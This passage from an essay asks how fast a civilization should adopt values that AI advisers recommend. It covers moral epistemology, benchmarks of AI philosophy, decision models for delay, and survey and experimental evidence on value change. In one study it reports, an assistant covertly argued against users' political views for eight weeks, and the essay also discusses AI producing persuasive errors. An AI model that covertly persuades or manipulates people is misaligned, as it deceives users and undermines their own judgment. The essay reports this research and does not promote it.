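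Order-dependence gives little reason to change slowly, though. AI advisers could work through the same material in ten thousand orders within a week. If nearly all the orders led to the same view about voles, order would not be the problem. If the orders split evenly between views, a civilization that took forty years would still be following just one of them, only more slowly. It should trust the conclusion less, which is a threshold reason.

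### Cases unlike any that people have lived through

The same commenter compares moral intuitions to data points. People have them only for situations they have experienced, and a trendline becomes less reliable the further it runs beyond the data. A high-school student may feel sure she wants to be a doctor because her parents would be proud, train for ten years, and find in her first month of work that she hates it.

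People in the wilderness civilization formed their concern for animals by living with dogs. The advisers extend it to billions of voles, most of which die within weeks of birth. If each of those deaths matters even slightly, a mild autumn that lets more voles breed and then starve could be a worse disaster than an earthquake. This conclusion could still be correct, but nobody is used to feeling that way about mild weather, so people's sense that the conclusion is absurd or obvious is weak evidence.

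Well-meaning AI could make such situations common. The computer scientist Wei Dai, who wrote *The Long (Self-)Correction*, had warned earlier that helpful AI systems might give people new powers faster than they could develop morally. Their values would then no longer apply, or would give almost random answers. Dai compares this to image-recognition software, which can classify ordinary photographs well but fail on slightly altered ones. An AI that searched for whatever people wanted most might similarly find things that they couldn't resist but that did them no good, as is already true of some video games.

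If the same powers arrived over thirty years instead of one, people would have time to find out which of their old reactions still made sense. This is mainly a reason to slow the arrival of those powers, rather than the revision of values. Once AI has transformed people's circumstances, their old values may fit worse than the advisers' values do, and keeping the old ones for another forty years would not be the cautious choice.

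### Pursuing an imperfect statement of values too hard

Any statement of a civilization's values will leave something out. The omission may do no harm until someone with great power acts on the statement. People often describe this problem with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Advisers with the goal of "less suffering among wild animals", for example, could serve it by vaccinating foxes or by painlessly killing every wild animal.

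Careful philosophical theories can likewise agree about ordinary cases but disagree about which possible world is best. Bentham's Bulldog compares two views about how to value populations. *Totalism* adds up everyone's welfare. *Critical-level* theories count an extra life as good only if its welfare is above a certain level. Both views favour curing a sick child. But the best possible world on a critical-level theory might contain only about 1 per cent of the value that totalists think possible. The best world for totalists might be worse than nothing on a critical-level theory, if it consisted of vast numbers of lives just below the critical level.

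Bentham's Bulldog takes this as a reason to put wise AIs in charge, because so much depends on getting hard questions right. The commenter who raised the problem of order concludes instead that people should not pursue any set of values too hard. They could begin with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty. The commenter also considers tying all future change to the values of 2026, but recognizes that if earlier civilizations had done the same with their own values, they would have made wives' obedience to their husbands permanent.

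Moderation of this kind limits how far a civilization goes, not how fast. It could start treating sick animals this year while ruling out redesigning or removing whole species. Waiting forty years would not reduce the flaw in its statement of values unless somebody spent those years improving the statement.

### Persuasive but mistaken philosophy

Some arguments change minds without being sound. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines a family of arguments that could do this to people and to AI systems. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. *Evolutionary debunking arguments* apply the same reasoning to values. According to these arguments, natural selection shaped our values by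 favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, so we have no reason to think that it led us to moral truths.

Some versions attack only certain values. Dale and Saad cite François Jaquet's argument that the evolutionary origins of our preference for our own species undermine its justification. The advisers could use this argument on behalf of voles. Other versions attack all moral values, so they would also undermine the advisers' proposals.

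Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of these arguments work, but Dale and Saad point out that the arguments can do damage even if they don't. They describe an engineer whose values are correct, but whose evidence misleadingly supports a sweeping debunking argument. It would seem wrong for her to simply build those values into an AI. A bad argument can thus make it reasonable to give up good values. They also suggest using such arguments as tests, because a system that loses its values when exposed to one will probably be vulnerable to others.

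Dai worries that AI will be better at producing persuasive errors than at catching them. Developers can train an AI to persuade just by counting how many people it converts, but to train one to protect people from manipulation, they would first need to know how manipulation differs from a good argument, and nobody has a precise account of that.

Given time, critics can expose a bad argument, but this doesn't always happen. Dialectical materialism, one of Dai's examples of plausible but misleading philosophy, remained the official philosophy of the Soviet Union for about seventy years, partly because the state punished its critics.

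### Dai's Long Self-Correction

Dai sees these failures as signs that humans are broadly unready for very powerful AI. *The Long (Self-)Correction* proposes its title as an alternative to an "AI Pause", which leaves open what the pause is for, and a "Long Reflection", which suggests that people mainly need more time to think. Dai thinks people need to change, because they are too flawed to build, oversee or serve as models for such AI.

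The essay lists eight flaws that look hard to fix even with AI assistance. People have no workable moral framework. They are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and they don't realize how bad. In practice their morality is a kind of status game, which in most places discourages careful thought. They care a great deal about rank and power, which not everyone can have, but they rarely admit it. They are easy to manipulate. They don't understand what philosophy is, so they can't tell how to get better at it. Because they underestimate these problems, they keep trusting partial solutions.

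Dai has hope because people have "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress on these problems over a very long time. They may continue to do so if nobody gains the power to derail the process permanently.

Toby Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He too is encouraged by what a messy mixture of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society has achieved over three thousand years. He thinks this process should reach the right place if people remove the traps and give it long enough, ideally thousands of years. He would avoid giving it a formal structure, which could become another trap. Ord and Dai differ mainly about what should come first. Ord would secure humanity against catastrophe and then reflect, although he calls this a simplification. Dai thinks humanity won't be secure until it has largely corrected itself, since until then it could drift somewhere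 bad or stop early out of overconfidence.

Several commenters doubt the list. One argues that morality is a set of rules that helped tribes survive, so lacking a complete theory of it is no more a flaw than lacking a complete theory of manners. The same person warns that most people do things only because they want status, and that removing this desire might leave them unmotivated. Another asks how anyone would know when humans had become safe, and suspects the answer is never.

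Unless we know what caused past moral progress, we can't tell whether more time would produce more of it. One commenter attributes most of it to technology, arguing that machines made it cheaper to do without slaves and cameras made it riskier for public figures to behave badly. If so, a civilization that only waited would stay as it was. If progress came from argument, AI might produce centuries' worth of it in a few years. If it came from many people with different blind spots correcting each other, AI could even slow it down, because a handful of similar systems might come to do most of the thinking. A long delay makes the most sense if progress came from generations living under different customs and comparing the results, which AI can't easily speed up.

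Dai may also be asking for more than a decent outcome requires. *The argument from philosophical difficulty* (2019), an earlier essay by Dai, discusses how much hard philosophy the future depends on. A commenter asked whether people could get a pretty good future while leaving many questions open, and Dai conceded that there was a significant chance of getting lucky.

### Could AI philosophers catch the mistakes?

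The obvious reply is that capable AI philosophers would also know about these failures, and could vary the order of the arguments, flag intuitions about unfamiliar cases, and attack their own conclusions. Bentham's Bulldog gives some reasons for optimism. Superintelligent AIs could devise ways of making other AIs better at philosophy, and AIs can presumably imitate whatever enables humans to know the philosophy they already know. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them, so he thinks it is important that they approach philosophy as humans would.

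Still, people would have to know that an AI had this ability before they relied on it. In mathematics, they can check its answers. In one 2026 test of research-level problems, according to Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, mathematicians marked the best model's answers and found that six or seven out of ten were basically right. AI has since gone much further, and many of its mathematical results from 2026 came with proofs that a computer can check line by line, so a person who could never have found such a proof can still be sure that it works. There is no comparable way to check the claim that a vole's pain matters as much as a dog's.

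*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* tries to avoid this problem by judging arguments instead of conclusions. People who disagree about utilitarianism can often agree that a particular objection to it is relevant, or that it rests on a misreading. The team collected 951 critiques of philosophical positions and rated them on criteria such as correctness, clarity and how much of the position each would overturn if it succeeded.

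One of the positions is a joke proof that moral conclusions can follow from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all her beliefs are true. Its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". The human raters gave this critique an overall score of almost zero, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. The hidden "ought" is in the second premise. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, scored the critique at 0.9 out of 1 and praised its insight.

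Across the whole dataset, the best model the team tested, GPT-5, had an error score of 0.080 when it ranked critiques of the same position, while random guessing scored 0.173. A few small models did no better than guessing. More surprisingly, "thinking", in which a model works through a problem at length before it answers, hardly improved the scores and sometimes made them worse. The team's best guess is that developers train this ability mainly on mathematics and code, where they can verify the answers, and that it doesn't carry over well to philosophy. If that is right, even great progress in mathematics is weak evidence that AI can be trusted on ethics. But the newest models the team tested date from 2025, and later models may do much better.

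A model could score well on this dataset by recognizing writing style, because the long critiques the team wrote were almost always good and the long ones written by AI were more often bad. A more basic weakness is that the dataset measures agreement with a few raters, so an AI with better judgment than theirs would lose points where it disagreed with them.

Other tests have the same limit. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) uses 489 US Supreme Court cases, each with the Court's opinion and a dissent. It checks models against the work of law-trained annotators and finds both abilities and limitations. *AI Philosophy Competition* invited mainly AI-written essays by the end of October 2026. A panel of philosophers that includes David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves is to judge them, with results due at the end of January. Leiter Reports' *AI Philosophy Competition* (2026) calls the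 judges good but notes that they lean towards technical areas, where language models might be expected to do better. A commenter on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) questions the standard of human expertise itself, disputing that human experts think better than language models.

Bentham's Bulldog proposes surveying professional philosophers, building benchmarks, and letting AIs make low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, before they make larger ones. These checks would catch an incompetent adviser, but they would be worse at catching one that was brilliant on every question philosophers can assess and wrong about something they can't. In a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, William MacAskill discussed how "absurdly useful" ChatGPT is for analytic philosophy. As a philosopher, he can reject its bad answers, but most citizens would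 have to trust the advisers.

Asking more AIs to review an argument may help less than it seems to. Suppose the argument contains a mistake and each of ten AI reviewers has an even chance of missing it. If they work independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in a thousand. Now suppose there is a one in five chance that the mistake lies in a blind spot they all share, perhaps because they learned from the same books. The chance that all ten miss it rises to just over one in five. A million more reviewers of the same kind would hardly lower it, so the civilization would need a different kind of evidence.

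### What a delay is worth

Some invented numbers show when it pays to wait for that evidence. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the advisers' endpoint is better than the civilization's present values, in which case the change is worth +100. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is worse, and then the change is worth −300. Keeping the present values is worth 0. If the civilization adopts the new values irreversibly today, the expected value is

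0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20.

That is better than nothing, but the civilization has other options. It could wait, losing 5, until it knows whether the endpoint is better, and change only if it is. It could also start a trial now and reverse it if things go badly, losing only 10 in that case.

| Choice | If the endpoint is better | If the endpoint is worse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
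| Adopt irreversibly now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 95 | −5 | 75 |
| Start a reversible trial now | 100 | −10 | 78 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then adopt irreversibly | 95 | −305 | 15 |

Waiting raises the value from 20 to 75 only because the civilization learns something that could change its decision. If it waits just as long and learns nothing, the value falls to 15, which is worse than acting at once. For example, a government gains nothing by setting an argument aside for ten years and then acting on it without having studied it further.

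The trial does slightly better than waiting, since the civilization gets the benefits from the start. This advantage depends on people noticing the mistake. If they notice it only half the time, and otherwise make the change permanent, the trial is worth 49.

The numbers also show why Dai cares so much about overconfidence. Irreversible adoption has a positive expected value only if the chance that the endpoint is better exceeds 75 per cent. A civilization that believes the chance is 80 per cent when the evidence supports only 70 would expect to gain 20, when the evidence implies an expected loss of 20. Under the same error, the reversible trial is still worth 67. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill similarly objects that locking in today's best guesses could make permanent some errors that nobody can see yet.

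Learning usually comes bit by bit, so we can also ask how long to wait. Suppose each year of waiting costs 1, and the chance that a mistake stays hidden halves every five years. The expected value of waiting *T* years, and then adopting irreversibly if no mistake has turned up, is

80 − 60 × (1/2)^(*T*/5) − *T*.

The 60 is the expected loss from a mistake that nobody finds (0.2 × 300). The table compares this with a case where fast inquiry halves the chance of such a mistake every year and a case where people learn nothing.

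| Years of waiting | Nothing learned | Chance halves every five years | Chance halves every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 45 | 73 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 70 |
| 15 | 5 | 57.5 | 65 |
| 20 | 0 | 56 | 60 |
| 40 | −20 | 40 | 40 |

The best wait is about fifteen years if learning is slow and a little over five if it is fast. So the better AI gets at finding mistakes, the less delay this argument supports. A civilization that could never learn anything should either act now or drop the idea.

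### What only time can teach

How quickly people find a mistake depends on where in the reasoning it lies. If the advisers have confused two senses of "harm", a clever critic could find the confusion in an afternoon, even though forty years of ordinary life might never reveal it. Waiting also won't settle the dispute between totalists and critical-level theorists over whether adding a barely happy life makes the world better.

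People can also misjudge how the new values would affect those who held them. Citizens who came to care deeply about voles might find every winter unbearable, or they might grow numb to protect themselves and become colder towards each other as well. They might also become kinder in general. The advisers could make predictions from what people have written about grief, nursing or farm life, but they would be extrapolating too, because no society has ever lived by these values.

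Some of this evidence takes years to appear. If a hard winter comes once in ten years, a two-year trial will probably miss it. Children raised with the new values will need about twenty years to reach adulthood, and longer to show what sort of parents they make. Early enthusiasm can also mislead. Another commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* points out that people can want something, enjoy it, or approve of it afterwards without doing the other two. A town might vote eagerly for the new values, find them exhausting, and years later be proud of having kept them, but a survey in the first summer would record only the eagerness.

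People's later approval of a change in their values would prove little, so they should write down beforehand what they would count as failure. A rise in suicides or in neglected children, for example, is something that holders of both the old and the new values can recognize as bad. Where they disagree about what counts as failure, more years of experience won't settle the matter.

The scale of a trial also limits what it can teach. One commenter on Dai's essay compares studying today's AI to prepare for later systems with building a treehouse to learn how to build a skyscraper. A single tended valley could show how families there cope with the work and the grief, but not how a whole country would cope with no wild forest left to visit. To learn that, the civilization would have to extend the change in stages large enough to teach something new.

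None of this evidence accumulates while everyone waits. Some people have to begin, in a way that they and their neighbours can still undo.

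## How fast people's values change, with and without AI

Nobody has yet watched a society adopt values that an AI recommended, so there is no direct evidence of how soon a whole civilization could come to care about wild animals such as voles if a few valleys began tending theirs. The nearest evidence comes from surveys that have asked people the same moral questions for about fifty years, and from recent experiments in which chatbots tried to change people's minds.

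### Changes of mind and changes of generation

A society's average opinion can shift because people change their minds, or because older people die and younger people with different views take their place. Sociologists call the second process *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is everyone born in the same few years.

American opinion about banning communist books from public libraries changed almost entirely because younger generations replaced older ones. In 1972, according to The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do*, 42 per cent of Americans wanted a ban, including 55 per cent of those aged 45 or older but only 25 per cent of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, about a quarter of all Americans wanted one, though the views of each birth cohort had barely changed. National support had fallen by roughly 0.4 of a percentage point a year.

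Attitudes to same-sex relationships changed much faster. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, analysed 39,772 people's answers to the same source, the General Social Survey. Between 1973 and 2018, the share of Americans who called sex between two adults of the same sex "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8 to 58.3 per cent. To separate the two processes, Kranjac and Wagmiller estimated how acceptance varied with people's year of birth and with the year of the survey. They then calculated

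change within cohorts = (effect of one survey year) × (years elapsed)

replacement = (effect of one birth year) × (rise in the average birth year).

| Period | Change within cohorts, in points | Replacement, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

Before 1991, more tolerant cohorts were replacing less tolerant ones, but existing cohorts were becoming less tolerant as they aged, so national opinion hardly moved. After that, existing cohorts also became more tolerant, and from 2002 changes within cohorts produced nearly four fifths of the shift. Acceptance rose by 1.9 percentage points a year after 2004, faster than replacement alone could have raised it. If adults live for about sixty years after turning eighteen, replacement would move opinion by only 1.7 points a year, even if every young adult held the new value and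 no older person did.

People's views on related moral questions can change at very different speeds. *Sexual morality*, which charts answers to several questions about sex, shows that nearly everyone disapproves of adultery, a view that has barely changed in more than fifty years.

Fast changes can also reverse. In 1996, when Gallup first asked, 27 per cent of Americans supported legal same-sex marriage, according to Newsday. Mulvihill and Thomson-Deveaux (2026) report that support reached 71 per cent in 2022 and 2023 and has since fallen to 65 per cent. Among Republicans it fell from 55 per cent to 37, roughly its level in 2015, according to Axios' *Republican support for marriage equality, LGBTQ+ rights sinks* (2026). Generational replacement doesn't guarantee improvement either. *Public Support for Democracy in the United States Has Declined Generationally* finds that each cohort born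 after the 1940s has supported democracy less than the one before it.

### How often adults change for good

Panel surveys can show which individuals changed because they interview the same people repeatedly, unlike surveys that question different people each time. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) used panels that had interviewed Americans three times, about two years apart.

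A man might say in his first interview that most people can be trusted, and in his second that they can't. If he has changed his mind, his third answer should resemble the second more than the first, but if he was only in a bad mood that day, it is as likely to resemble the first as the second. Vaisey and Kiley compared these two patterns in 536 sets of data, drawn from 183 questions and three panels. Settled views with temporary variation fitted better in 71 per cent of cases, lasting change fitted better in 16 per cent, and the rest were inconclusive.

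Only three questions showed lasting change in every panel, and one was whether the person had a gun at home. This suggests the method works, since a gun stays in a house until somebody gets rid of it. But each panel covered only about four years, and the method doesn't show how many people changed. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses six longer-running panels and cites growing evidence that adults' attitudes and values change after major life transitions. Adults may be more changeable than a four-year panel suggests, at least when their circumstances change.

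The subject also matters. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, studied 56 questions that the World Values Survey put to people in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question they calculated

*τ* = (variation explained by birth cohort alone) / (variation explained by birth cohort and survey year together).

If *τ* is close to 1, knowing when people answered adds little to knowing when they were born, so replacement explains most of the change. Replacement tended to explain more of the change on more sensitive topics. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey suggest that sensitive beliefs may be central to how people see the world, and that people who avoid a topic rarely learn that others have changed their minds. Homosexuality is an exception, since many adults changed their views about it.

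It is hard to guess which pattern the wilderness case would follow. A family that scattered a grandmother's ashes beside a forest may not want to discuss whether the forest is a place of mass suffering. If most families felt that way, values might not change until their children's generation.

### Whether moral argument moves societies

The AI advisers offer people an argument, so it matters whether arguments have changed people's values before. In 2013 the Pew Research Center asked Americans who had changed their minds about same-sex marriage why they had done so. According to The Society Pages, about a third said they knew someone gay, and a quarter said they had grown older, become more open or thought about it more. Fewer mentioned a general belief in equal rights. People are not always good judges of what changed their minds, but these answers suggest that abstract principles played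 a fairly small part.

In *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, Rehren and Blunden (2024) distinguish two ways moral reasoning could cause progress. It is a *direct* cause if so many people reason their way to better beliefs that society changes. It is an *indirect* cause if a few people reach conclusions by reasoning, which then spread by other means, such as law, rhetoric, economic pressure or the wish to fit in.

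Their main target is a theory by the philosophers Victor Kumar and Richmond Campbell, who think reasoning is a direct cause. According to Kumar and Campbell, people notice that they treat two similar cases differently, dislike the inconsistency and revise one of their judgments. The advisers' comparison of the dog and the vole is this kind of argument.

Rehren and Blunden find that the theory's evidence for such revisions comes from three papers about runaway trolleys. In these experiments, people judge whether to save five lives by pushing one person into a trolley's path or by flipping a switch that diverts it towards one person. Those who consider the push first are more likely to judge the two acts alike. Kumar and Campbell take this to show people making their judgments consistent, but other psychologists explain it differently, and judgments about trolleys are weak evidence of how people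 revise their views on slavery or the position of women. Rehren and Blunden conclude that we have no idea whether moral reasoning directly causes moral progress.

They leave open that it might be an indirect cause. If it is, faster inquiry would do little to speed up adoption. AI advisers could produce a thousand years of moral argument in a month, but their conclusions would still have to spread through friendships, schools, courts and fashion, which can carry bad conclusions as easily as good ones.

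### A revision by force

A government can try to change people's values by force. In 1966 Mao Zedong launched the Cultural Revolution, partly to defeat his rivals and partly to change what Chinese people cared about. Groups of students called Red Guards attacked the "Four Olds": old ideas, culture, customs and habits. They wrecked temples, burned books and family records, and denounced their teachers and sometimes their own parents. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred thousand to about two million.

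Public behaviour changed within weeks, but much of it changed back after Mao died in 1976. Temples reopened and families rebuilt their ancestral halls. The state had campaigned against Confucius in the early 1970s, but in 2004 it began opening Confucius Institutes abroad. In 2008 it made the traditional day for tending ancestors' graves a public holiday.

The Cultural Revolution was violent as well as fast, so its failure doesn't show that a rapid change would fail if people chose it freely. But it suggests that outward conformity can be a misleading sign of what people value. A survey of Beijing in 1967 would have found almost unanimous enthusiasm for the new values, yet many people returned to old customs once it was safe. The deaths and the burning of books could not be reversed.

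### Hanson on cultural drift

Norms can also change quickly without anyone forcing them to. The economist Robin Hanson thinks this is happening throughout the modern world and calls it *cultural drift*. In *Our Big Oops*, he compares humanity to a driver who can stay on a winding road only by steering quickly enough for the car's speed. For most of history, natural selection did the steering. People copied the norms around them, and cultures with harmful norms died out or gave way to their neighbours.

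Three hundred years ago the world had hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed reluctantly and often faced war, famine and disease. Today the world economy doubles in less than twenty years, people admire activists who overturn old norms, elites everywhere share much the same culture, and cultures hardly ever die. Hanson accepts that selection still works well on technology and business methods, which one firm can change by itself, but he worries about norms that everyone has to share.

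Variety matters so much to the argument because cultures that avoid a disastrous norm can replace those that adopt it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that any culture has a one in ten chance of adopting such a norm in a given century. Among a thousand separate cultures, about nine hundred will avoid it. If the whole world shares a single culture, there is a one in ten chance that everyone adopts the norm and no other culture is left to replace theirs.

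Hanson's main example of a harmful trend is low fertility. He expects the world's population to peak and then shrink, while small religious groups such as the Amish keep doubling every twenty years. At that rate a group grows about a thousandfold in two centuries. *Abstraction Worsens Drift* adds that people copy abstract values less accurately than specific customs, because each person has to work out the general principle from what others do. The wilderness civilization would be replacing its specific custom of leaving the forest alone with an abstract concern for suffering wherever it occurs.

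One objection is that selection favours whatever helps a culture last and spread, which may be conquest or the subjection of women. Hanson replies that a culture that dies out can't achieve anything else it cares about. That is a good reason to avoid values that would destroy a society, but it doesn't help people choose among the many values a society could survive with. Another objection is that if Hanson is right that norms have been drifting for more than a century, slowing change now would preserve many of the mistakes. People can also notice and correct some harms without waiting for a culture to collapse, although Hanson doubts that they do this well enough.

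Hanson's argument supports changing slowly only if selection has time to act during the delay. Differences in fertility take centuries to have much effect, so spreading a change over forty years instead of one would hardly help. The argument more strongly supports preserving different cultures. If some regions kept the old love of wildness, people could compare how the regions fared. Hanson thinks that dividing the world into many insular groups would help but would be hard to enforce and would greatly reduce innovation.

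### What a conversation with an AI can do

In recent experiments, AI has moved opinions in minutes by amounts that took years in the surveys. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI or a human, usually for about 15 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, talking to the AI moved ratings about 13 points towards the position it argued for. Ordinary people moved them 4.7 points, professional canvassers 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, 8.3.

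The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, whereas the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, but participants could hardly tell whether those claims were accurate. This is another reason people's later approval of a change proves little.

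In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

These people talked to the AI because researchers paid them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then split them into three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone), but only when the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary assistant, and one of them finished with one openly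 persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread), while the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. If the proposal had been on a ballot, the covert argument would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21, though the 1-point estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect.

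Covert persuasion failed partly because the subject seldom came up. The assistant raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and four in ten users in the covert group never encountered it, even after the team added features to encourage talk about economics. But this doesn't fully explain the failure, because users whose conversations offered the most openings heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest, yet changed their minds no more. Users also rated the covert assistant as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

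This makes a companion app less likely to quietly turn a city against its nature reserves in one summer. Most people rarely discuss wildlife with a chatbot, and they would soon find an app that kept bringing it up suspicious or tiresome. A government might shift opinion far more by openly inviting everyone to discuss the reserves with an AI.

### Moral advice and how long it lasts

Some experiments have studied moral reasoning, which is closer to people's basic values than a view about basic income is. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that reasoned from moral rules and another that reasoned from the total well-being an act would produce. They had 124 people discuss twenty dilemmas with one or the other. In half of the dilemmas, the rules and the consequences favoured different choices, so the team could measure people's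 attachment to each separately. Both groups moved towards their chatbot's way of thinking and still differed two weeks later. However, people answered the same twenty dilemmas each time, so they may partly have been remembering particular discussions.

In a second experiment, with 274 people, the rule-based chatbot made participants more attached to rules, and this made them less inclined to vote for any of eleven new policies, ranging from abortion rights to compulsory military service. Lyu and colleagues think that people who focus on rules would rather leave things alone than endorse a change that might break a rule. If so, an AI adviser could make a population slower to revise anything, even things the adviser never discussed.

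*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that advice against sacrificing one person to save five influenced people's judgments whether or not the chatbot gave a reason. A civilization could therefore come to agree with its AI advisers without most people considering the advisers' reasons.

Researchers have also begun to measure how long such effects last. The figures for Velez and colleagues in the table below come from a side experiment in which they paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot. For some users, the chatbot presented social media favourably. The last row covers cases where a chatbot argued that an act was worse than the participant had thought.

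| Experiment | What it measured | Effect at the time | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Agreement with a policy, out of 100 | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Gift from a £1 bonus | 21 pence | None detectable after about 4.5 months |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinion of social media | 0.17 standard deviations | 0.10 after three weeks |
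| Lyu and colleagues | Gap between the groups in concern for total well-being | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 after two weeks |
| *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* | How immoral an act seems, on a 9-point scale | 1.3 points | 1.5 points after two weeks |

The changes in moral judgments look more durable than the changes in policy opinions, but the researchers checked the moral judgments much sooner. If the 12.9-point effect faded at a steady rate to 1.9 points over ten months, it halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, nine tenths of it would have remained after two weeks. A two-week follow-up therefore can't show whether a change is permanent or will mostly fade within a year.

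The experiment in the last row was also small, with 53 participants, of whom 47 returned. They rated the persuasive chatbot as no more convincing than a neutral one, so they probably did not notice its influence. The chatbot also had little consistent effect on how severely they wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Someone who had really come to see an act as worse might also want a harsher punishment.

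Whether AI makes people's moral views more alike depends on how many different systems they use and what each one argues for. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots moved the views of two similar groups apart, so a country divided between two such advisers might polarize, while one that relied on a single adviser might converge. In *Brief chatbot interactions*, the chatbot argued for leniency about acts that a participant had judged harshly and for strictness about acts the participant had judged mildly. Among people who met both kinds of argument, the gap between the average ratings of the two kinds of act shrank from 4.3 points at first to 2.3 points two weeks later. The chatbot had made each person's judgments of the two kinds of act more alike, which is different from making people agree with each other.

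AI may also be better at weakening convictions than at creating them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI could lower people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but could not raise it. Citizens who talked to an AI about the reserves might stop valuing wildness without starting to value anything else instead.

### From opinions to values

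Each of these experiments measured a rating, a judgment about an invented case, or a gift of less than a pound, all of which a person can change in a moment. On Callard's account, valuing something also involves feeling and acting differently. To detect such a change, researchers would have to find out whether people gave up weekends to nurse sick hares, voted for higher taxes to pay for vets, or brought up their children to notice a hard frost. They would also need to follow people for years to see whether the concern lasted when it required sacrifices.

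The surveys have a similar weakness, since a person can tell an interviewer that same-sex relationships are "not wrong at all" and still be upset when a son comes out. But they at least record views that people kept or dropped over decades of ordinary life, and they suggest a rough range for how fast people adopt a new value. At 0.4 of a point a year, the pace at which views on communist books changed, acceptance would take about 125 years to rise from 10 to 60 per cent. At 1.9 points a year, the pace for same-sex relationships after 2004, it would take about 26 years.

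By this standard, forty years would be quite fast for a moral revision, and none of these surveys has recorded a civilization converting most of its people in a single year. AI might make faster change possible by tutoring people patiently or by helping them meet people who already live by the new values. No experiment has yet tested this for a value as deep as the love of wildness.

Opinion, though, could move very quickly. Suppose that 40 per cent of citizens favour ending the wild reserves, and that in the week before a referendum everyone has one open conversation with an AI that supports the change. If the effect were as large as in Velez and colleagues' experiment, about 60 per cent would vote in favour. If it then faded as quickly as in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, most of the people who had switched sides would switch back within a year. By then the government might already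 have released a genetic change that it could not recall.

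## What waiting costs

Waiting reduces the risk that a government will act on a sudden swing of opinion and do something it can never undo, but it also prolongs any harm caused by a civilization's present values. The victims go on suffering while everyone else gets used to the new values, and seldom have any say in how long that takes.

### Wrongs that a society doesn't recognize

In the wilderness case, the AI advisers have at least identified who might be suffering. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that nearly every society has committed terrible wrongs without knowing it, and that ours is probably doing so now. Williams calls wrongdoing a moral catastrophe if it is serious and large-scale, and if many members of society share responsibility for it.

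The first argument that our values have blind spots is inductive. The Romans congratulated themselves on having abolished human sacrifice while they crucified people and owned slaves. Hundreds of generations have thought they had the right values, and nearly all of them had horrific blind spots. It would be surprising if our generation had none.

The second argument is that a society can go wrong in many ways. It can be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, how to punish criminals, how much to give to the poor or what it owes to future generations. Suppose people are 95 per cent confident that each of fifteen practices is not catastrophic, and that the fifteen questions are independent. The chance that they are right about all fifteen is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 per cent.

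Williams considers this figure conservative, partly because some of the possible mistakes exclude each other. A country can't punish its criminals both too harshly and too leniently. If all fifteen mistakes excluded each other, the chance that people were making one of them would be 75 per cent. But if a single error about who matters lay behind all fifteen, the chance would be only 5 per cent. So the calculation doesn't give a reliable number, but it does show that someone can be confident in each practice and still have little reason to be confident that all of them are right.

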